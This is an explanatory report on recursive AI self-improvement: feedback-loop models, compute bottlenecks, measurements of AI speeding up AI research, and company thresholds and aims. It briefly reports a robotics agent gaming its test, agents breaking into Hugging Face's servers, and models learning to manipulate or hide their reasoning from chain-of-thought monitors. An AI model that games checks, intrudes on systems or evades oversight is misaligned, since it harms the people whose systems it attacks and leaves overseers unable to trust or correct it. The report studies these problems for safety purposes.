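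Suppose software on a fixed stock of chips can never become more than M times as good as today's. A simple way to model this limit is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − A/M, which starts close to 1 and falls to 0 at the limit. With L at 1.2 and B at 1, the growth rate peaks when A reaches one-sixth of M. The peak is only about 2.3 times the starting rate if M is 1,000, and about nine times if M is a million. An L/B above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a large acceleration, which also depends on how far software can improve.

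Nobody knows how much room AI has to improve. Forethought sees no good reason to think the limit is just above human ability. Developers will probably train the first fully automated AI researchers with far more computation than a person's brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

Time is another limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If each new generation of AI took three months to build, progress could still be very fast, but never infinitely fast. That would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero. Companies could shorten it by using some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Companies could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

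### Measuring the feedback loop

The growth model assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough today, while people still do much of the work. The nine economists describe it as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. If 1% better algorithms make models 2% more capable, 1% more capable models add 0.3% to research effort, and 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% better, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. Each 1% gain then leads to a further gain of only 0.6%, which is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. The general condition is

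$$\frac{L}{B} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where ε_{R,C} is the response of research effort to AI capabilities and ε_{C,A} is the response of capabilities to better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate L/B by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate ε_{C,A} at 6.5 from how the index rises with training compute. On this scale, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They have almost no direct evidence for ε_{R,C}, so they calculate how large it would have to be for self-improvement to sustain itself. The threshold is 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort.

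The actual response seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that using Claude makes them about four times as productive. If Claude made no difference in early 2025, productivity has risen by ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

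Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. But other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold. That rate would raise L/B to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they found.

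The average over 16 points also doesn't show how the effect changed. If the first eight points raised productivity by 20% and the last eight multiplied it by 3.3, the recent response would already be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and conclude that the loops are strengthening but not yet self-sustaining. In a separate METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution is fair, because the numbers are too uncertain to establish that the loop is below the threshold.

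### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities, as opposed to the "broad" ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Because a computer can check changes to training code in minutes, AI might become very good at making that code faster without getting much better at running a hospital. AI research could then accelerate while most other work changed slowly. The narrow progress might later improve broad capabilities too, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

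Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing to 55%. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total only to 50%, so training never becomes more than twice as efficient unless AI learns to improve the other process too. An algorithm can also have little room left to improve. For example, a program that already runs a chip at half its theoretical maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

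People can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which provide more AI labour per chip, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If people have to do a tenth of the work themselves, unlimited AI labour on the rest makes the whole job at most ten times as fast, and only capability gains can raise that limit.

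### A reproduction number for AI

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* borrows an idea familiar from epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other, and improvements in AI compound if each one leads to more than its own size in further improvement. The paper defines the reproduction number as

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Testing, human review and a shortage of computing power can all reduce χ.

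This threshold is the same as the L/B threshold in the growth model. If capability is the logarithm of A, then χa equals L, σ equals B, and the reproduction number is L/B. Including χ as a separate factor makes the effect of bottlenecks easier to see. If L is 1.2 and B is 1, but only 80% of the potential gain reaches the next system, the reproduction number drops from 1.2 to 0.96 and progress no longer accelerates by itself. Careful human review could have this effect, but not necessarily if people review the work efficiently.

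The length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains compound. If a small lead grows by a factor of at most 1.2 each cycle, and an improvement takes half a year to feed into the next system, the lead can grow by at most 44% a year. A shorter cycle can raise that limit, but hiring more researchers can't.

Feedback can matter even when this number stays below 1. In one simulation where it did, feedback cut the time to reach the paper's threshold for superintelligence from 96 years to 74. The inputs were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures aren't forecasts.

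Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's work. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Can better ideas replace experiments?

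The basic growth model and these examples leave open whether a fixed stock of chips would hold AI research back. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. A million AI researchers might think of far more ideas but have to wait for chips to test them.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a formula such as

$$S = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}N^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

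S is the pace of software progress, K is computing power and N is research labour, all equal to 1 today. When ρ is negative, neither K nor N can fully replace the other. If K stays at 1 and N grows without limit, the pace can't rise above 2^(1/|ρ|) times today's. Epoch AI pointed to a study of US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, unlimited numbers of AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today.

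Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes the comparison with manufacturing. The factory studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas automated research could raise the ratio of labour to chips by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. Smarter researchers could also choose experiments better, stop failing ones early and catch bugs before wasting chip time on them.

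Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, progress could reach at most 32 times today's pace, so the bottleneck would matter mainly in the later stages. Forethought's author put the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Such an explosion is a much more extreme event than an L/B slightly above 1.

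Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the trade-off in AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how the companies' mix of staff and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If this measure, called the elasticity of substitution, is above 1, the companies can replace one input with the other fairly easily, and if it is below 1, each input limits the other.

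When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would allow a software-only explosion. It was −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

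Better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second version. If training becomes twice as efficient, each experiment gets more done, but so does the company's largest training run, and the experiments have to keep up with it. Being able to learn from small experiments helps only if that ability keeps improving. If AI researchers learned to predict a large model's behaviour from runs 1/10,000 of its size instead of 1/1,000, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments.

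The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing. If that share changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant. When they calculated the cost of computing differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

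Forethought has a historical argument against the second version. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. But many of the new algorithms may have been useful because training runs were growing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the improvements that help most at large scale are roughly those that take the most computing to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might soon use up the ideas that work at the scale those chips allow.

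Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing. Under a moderate version of the bottleneck, in which extra labour always helps, but by less each time, L/B shrinks to a third of its value. Their central estimates then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is too low for a software-only explosion. Forethought had also lowered its estimate for fixed hardware, from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2.

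Evidence from 2026 has not resolved the dispute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on the computing bottleneck mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the bottleneck out of its model. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams and measuring how much each team improves its algorithms. If teams with a tenth of the chips did nearly as well, and their improvements also worked in the largest models, Forethought's case would be much stronger. Testing the second condition takes a full-scale training run, which few organisations can afford.

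In practice, companies will keep adding computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include a slower feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, AI progress could still accelerate, but its pace would depend on factories, power supplies and local politics as well as software. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

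## How AI's contribution to AI research is measured

Whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself depends on how much each new model adds to research. No company measures this directly, because none builds the same model both with and without AI's help. Instead, companies publish figures ranging from the amount of code produced, which is a poor measure of progress, to the results of tests in which agents carry out an entire research project.

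### Code and agent hours

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. If a model writes 400 lines where an engineer would have written 50 for the same task, reviewers have more code to read and the count still rises eightfold.

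Even useful code may save less work than it seems to. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites them as work that wouldn't have been done without AI, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

OpenAI counts agents' working time, and in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour day, which a researcher could reach by running 25 agents for about an hour. Six hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours spent finding a serious bug.

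Spending has the same weakness as a measure. By mid-August, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from roughly $150 in early July. Willison guesses that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model cost more to run, part of the increase reflects a higher price rather than more work.

How often people have to step in is a more informative measure. OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning also remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

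Anthropic counts a coding session as successful only if Claude clearly finished the job without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions succeeded in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and staff may have become better at choosing tasks that Claude can do.

### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

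One reason for doubt is that people tend to answer such questions in terms of speed, which can rise much more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends four days of the week on experiments, where AI doesn't help, and one day using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 20 days by hand. She has done 24 days' worth of tasks in five days, a speedup of 4.8 times. Without AI, she would have skipped the dashboards and spent all five days on experiments. If the dashboards are worth as much to her project as a day and a half of experiments, AI has made her week only 10% more valuable.

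METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April to try to separate gains in speed from gains in value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. When the question was worded the same way for each year, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

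Even these lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the research on this kind of error, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

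METR (2026) used a cheaper method, having a model read 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Epoch AI points out that such comparisons also overstate productivity gains, because some of the code would not have been worth writing without AI.

### METR's trials

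A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on people's guesses. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The trial covered 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

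That trial is out of date because the developers mainly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that came out before agents could work alone for hours. But it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks seemed to take the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

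Selectively withholding tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 15 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. AI saves 37.5% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only 12.5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably say how long each task took. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but the trial provides only weak evidence of how much. As agents improve, fewer people will agree to work without AI, so this design will get harder to use.

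### Research tasks with a fixed goal

Tests on fixed tasks don't need a comparison group of people working without AI. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

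The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code, but the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient that code is. A company's real training code has far less waste to remove because engineers have tuned it for years, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speedup in real training.

OpenAI tests models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. Debugging is a large part of research, and these bugs are more realistic than most benchmark questions. But in each case a person had already noticed that something was wrong and decided it was worth fixing.

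Outside benchmarks show the same rapid progress. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small open model and ten hours on a single chip, and measures how much the agent can improve the model by training it further. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay on AI building itself, follows the scores in *Import AI 468*:

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% |
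| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By August 2026 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | By August 2026 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Locus | By August 2026 | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | | 51.1% |

Locus is software from the startup Intology that organises a model's research. It raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points, so tests with simpler software may understate what a model can do. On a variant of the benchmark that allowed over 4,000 chip-hours, Locus reached 51.6%, just above the human baseline. Clark expected agents to pass that baseline on the standard version before the end of 2026.

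### A whole project, and the next step in one

Anthropic's study of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, mentioned earlier, is a broader test, because the agents had to come up with the ideas, though people had set the problem. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model} - \text{weak model}}$$

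For example, if the weak model gets 60% of the answers right and the strong one 80%, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

The agents had more time than the two people, ten times as many hours if the people worked 40-hour weeks. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Many research ideas fail at that stage, so recovering 97% of the gap on small models may be worth much less than it sounds. Still, $18,000 is cheap for a research project, and a company could run dozens of them and keep the few results that transfer.

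To study something closer to research judgment, Anthropic looked at sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended question. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to go off course, gave several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A copy of Claude that was also given the session's outcome then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

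Those moments favour the models, because the researchers had made poor choices in all of them. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% on poor choices and 20% on strong ones, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor. The test therefore doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff, but it does suggest that a researcher could benefit from asking a model for a second opinion, especially when a project seems stuck.

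### Why faster tasks don't mean equally fast progress

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project 8 times faster and doesn't affect the rest. A project that took 100 days now takes 20 days for the unchanged part and 10 for the accelerated part, so it is 3.3 times faster. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

where p is the share of the work that AI accelerates and s is how much faster that share becomes. A spectacular speedup on a narrow task matters very little. If tuning code for speed is 5% of a project, doing it 52 times faster shortens the whole project by about 5%.

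The unchanged part also becomes more important as AI improves. In the first example, it takes up two-thirds of the new schedule. Doubling the speed of the AI-assisted work again, from 8-fold to 16-fold, would raise the overall speedup only from 3.3 to 4. Halving the part that AI can't help with, from 20% to 10% of the original work, would raise it to 4.7. Anthropic has already met this problem, as its engineers now add code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

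Limited computing power lowers the figure further. Suppose 40 of the 100 days are spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes 80% of the other 60 days' work 8 times faster. The project then takes 58 days, and the speedup is only 1.7. Researchers can start a second project while they wait, but if the company's chips are always busy, that project's experiments will have to wait too. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Its computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

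Optimists can dispute the 80% figure. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction may be only a single-digit percentage of research work, with Claude able to handle the rest. If people had to do 5% of the work and everything else became 8 times faster, research would be nearly 6 times faster overall. This speedup depends on Claude working without much supervision. The interventions that OpenAI recorded suggest that longer tasks still needed a good deal of supervision, at least until July.

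### Testing the product or the improver

Under Sunehag's definition, described earlier, a faster research team is not necessarily self-improving, because each system must also make the next improvement easier to find. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how often researchers test for anything like this. They searched an online archive for papers on recursive self-improvement posted up to October 17, 2026, and found 114 in which researchers had built and tested a system of this kind. In 90 of these, the researchers called their own system an example of recursive self-improvement.

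For each study, the team recorded 30 items, including what the system changed, which score guided the changes, and whether the final test used different tasks. They separated claims that the product had improved, such as a coding agent that fixes more bugs, from claims that the process had improved, such as a method that has become better at improving coding agents.

Of the 90 studies, 81 tested the final system on something beyond the tasks used to develop it, but only 54 clearly used test tasks that had played no part in selecting that system. Only 20 ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results, so in most studies a lucky run could explain the gain.

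Tests of the improver, the part of the system that proposes improvements, were much rarer. In 26 studies, researchers claimed that the improver had become better. They made some comparison related to the claim in 23 of these, but in only four did they give an earlier and a later improver identical systems to work on and the same budget. The later improver did better in three of those four, and the results were mixed in the other.

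To compare two improvers fairly, researchers have to start them on identical systems, because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose systems A and B both score zero on a test, and any improver can raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one will look eight times as good even though the two are equally capable. In one of the four sound comparisons, researchers made two copies of the same system. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2.

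Chance can also look like progress. If a process tries 99 changes that do nothing, and each measured score contains some random error, a few changes will still set new records. When the errors are independent, the score of the i-th version tested, counting the original as the first, is the highest so far with probability 1/i. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

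AIDE², the system described earlier that rewrote a research agent, kept seven of its 99 changes. That count alone is weak evidence of improvement, and the agent's results on four outside benchmarks are much better. A test that an agent can exploit is worse than a noisy one. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, the system kept passing its tests but never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The agent had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching the target.

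An AI assistant did most of the audit's first reading. When a person independently checked 30 of the studies, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements with the assistant. In that sample, 45% of the studies that claimed recursive self-improvement used properly separate test tasks, compared with 60% in the full count. The main finding about improvers is more reliable, because a person separately coded all the comparisons behind it. The audit covers only published research, and AI companies may have run better tests privately.

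Some of the companies' public tests partly meet the audit's standard. Anthropic's speedup test gives each model the same starting code, and PostTrainBench gives each agent the same models and computing budget. These tests are good evidence that newer models are better at improving small pieces of AI. But people did much of the work of building those models, with growing amounts of computing power, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from AI improving AI. To find out, a company could have two successive models each build a new model from the same starting point, with the same chips and amount of human help.

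### The companies' thresholds

The three leading companies have each defined levels of AI research ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's definitions below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google's come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Anthropic's threshold comes from version 3.0 of its policy, as summarised in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*.

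| Company and level | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Match a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Compress two years of AI progress into one |
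| Google, acceleration | Speed up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than in the past |
| Google, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar total cost |

Anthropic's threshold and Google's acceleration level measure the pace of progress, so AI could reach them while people still direct every project. Google's automation level measures who does the work, so AI could reach it without speeding up progress if agents were no faster than the people they replaced. The automation level also depends on cost, so agents that could do everything a research team does, but at ten times the price, wouldn't count.

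A threshold based on the pace of progress is hard to compare with reports of higher productivity. Suppose research labour accounts for a third of progress and computing for the rest, as in the moderate version of the computing bottleneck described earlier. The pace then rises with the cube root of labour. If Anthropic's staff really were four times as productive, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an eightfold gain in productivity. OpenAI's fivefold speedup would take a 125-fold gain. If labour accounts for more than a third of progress, much smaller gains would be enough.

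OpenAI reported that Astra's debugging score was below its "indicative threshold" for High, though it had already rated the model Critical for hacking. Anthropic published its productivity figures in June without saying that its own threshold had been reached, and Google set out its levels in April without saying that any model had reached one.

Google's acceleration level may be the easiest to cross without anyone being sure. It is defined as a substantial acceleration from historical rates, with no number specified, and it applies only after the acceleration has happened. Google plans to judge this partly from data on its own progress, which outsiders can't see. If a model reached one of Google's levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company says it would aim to inform the relevant government authorities, but it makes no similar commitment to tell the public.

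## What the AI companies say they are aiming at, and what they do

A company's thresholds describe when it would need stronger safeguards, but not what it is trying to build or how much delay it would accept to build it safely. Evidence on those questions comes from the company's public statements and commitments, how it uses its computing power and staff, and what it does when safety takes extra time.

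All of this evidence can mislead. A company can easily publish a warning, and it can rewrite a voluntary commitment that becomes inconvenient. Figures on computing are harder to present misleadingly, but most come from the companies, which choose what to release. Pausing work is expensive, but it doesn't necessarily show concern about AI safety, because a company that found intruders on its servers would pause anyway.

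How much any of this should change a reader's mind depends on how likely an insincere company would be to do the same thing:

$$\text{odds of sincerity after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{sincere})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{insincere})}$$

Many warnings from an AI company can be weaker evidence of its sincerity than one expensive decision, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose a sincere company would publish a warning 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. A reader who thought the company 50% likely to be sincere should move only to 60% after seeing the warning. Now suppose that, when ahead of its rivals, a sincere company would stop for six months 20% of the time and an insincere one 1% of the time. Seeing it stop should move the same reader from 50% to about 95%.

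### OpenAI's target

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", on time. It uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

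OpenAI relied on its own measurements for this claim, and the definition is easy to meet because a system that needs help several times during a task still counts as working under human direction. OpenAI's staff often had to step in on tasks of less than a day. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had earlier set a slightly different standard. Transformer quotes him as expecting interns that "can meaningfully accelerate our researchers". OpenAI thinks its agents are speeding up research meaningfully, but it gives no figure for the overall pace.

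OpenAI's next and larger step, targeted for 2028, is an automated researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it could set its own research questions. This would depend on high-level planning, the work that OpenAI's researchers have handed to agents least, and the company's published data offer little evidence so far that agents can do it.

OpenAI gives two main reasons for the project. Automated research could make advanced AI cheaper for everyone, and an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. It adds that these reasons don't necessarily justify pursuing rapid RSI, and that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choice. It wants a law requiring companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Such a law would let voters see how far the companies had got, but it wouldn't give them a way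 to stop the work.

### Pachocki's case for caution and for continuing

On the same day, OpenAI published Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026). Internal results have given him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he worries that nobody is prepared. Much of the essay explains why OpenAI's safety methods may not be good enough.

He describes two ways of training a model to behave well. In the first, a grader, usually another AI, rewards the model for following a written set of principles. This works well on average but may fail in situations that training didn't cover. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into the company's servers. In the second, developers train the model on data that encourages generally good patterns of thought. Later training on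 very hard goals can weaken these patterns, because the model may learn to distort its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever reaches the goal.

OpenAI's main check on both methods has been to read the chain of thought. It has tried not to reward or punish what models write there, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that read a model's internal activity, but he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

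Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, since it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument isn't strictly circular if the danger comes from somebody else. A hospital under attack from a criminal's AI agent needs a good defence whether or not OpenAI slows down. But if every leading developer reasons this way, each one's defensive model becomes part of the threat that the others cite. In his most concrete example, Pachocki says there is only a short time to tighten the security of critical systems with the best models available, which is a much stronger reason to use existing models quickly than to train smarter ones.

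The second reason OpenAI's chief scientist gives for focusing the company's research on RSI is that he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". But he stresses that greatly accelerating deep learning research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively.

Pachocki wants to steer automated research towards alignment and to coordinate a slowdown. He wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become widely mandated safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Until then he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, because no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He doesn't say how long that is, so nobody could use his statement to show that OpenAI had continued at full speed for too long.

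The essay may also have been a response to leaks about changes to the design of OpenAI's models. According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, the leaks had just raised fears about monitoring, and Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have led competitors to care less about monitoring.

### Anthropic's move from preparing to slowing

Anthropic describes RSI more as where current trends point than as a target, and its June essay gives no date. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a personal forecast in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). He didn't expect a model to train its own successor from start to finish in 2026, but thought it could happen within a year or two. He considered a small demonstration more likely in that time than a leading model, which costs far more and depends on the work of many people. His forecast covers about the same period as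 OpenAI's target but describes something more ambitious, because OpenAI's automated researcher would still have human supervisors.

In the June essay, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, which it thinks unlikely. AI could do most of the development under human direction, which it thinks likely. Or AI could build its own successors, and the pace of progress would then depend on how much computing power was available. Anthropic is least sure how alignment would turn out in the third. Models might solve the problem themselves, or might be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. But rare faults might instead pass from each model to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

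The company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. It expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a company that cheated could take the lead.

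In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. One of his reasons was how quickly AI had advanced since the summer. This was a change of emphasis from June, when his main worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was that politics moved too slowly.

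Amodei did not argue for stopping. He has long held that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and that careful companies can force others to compete on safety. In November, he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

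### Other developers

Google DeepMind's research on RSI and Google's thresholds, both described earlier, show that the company takes the possibility seriously, but neither sets a date for building an automated researcher. There is even less evidence about the aims of Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Meta's chief AI scientist signed the employee statement discussed below. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Their responses don't commit them to anything or show how much of their companies' research they mean to automate.

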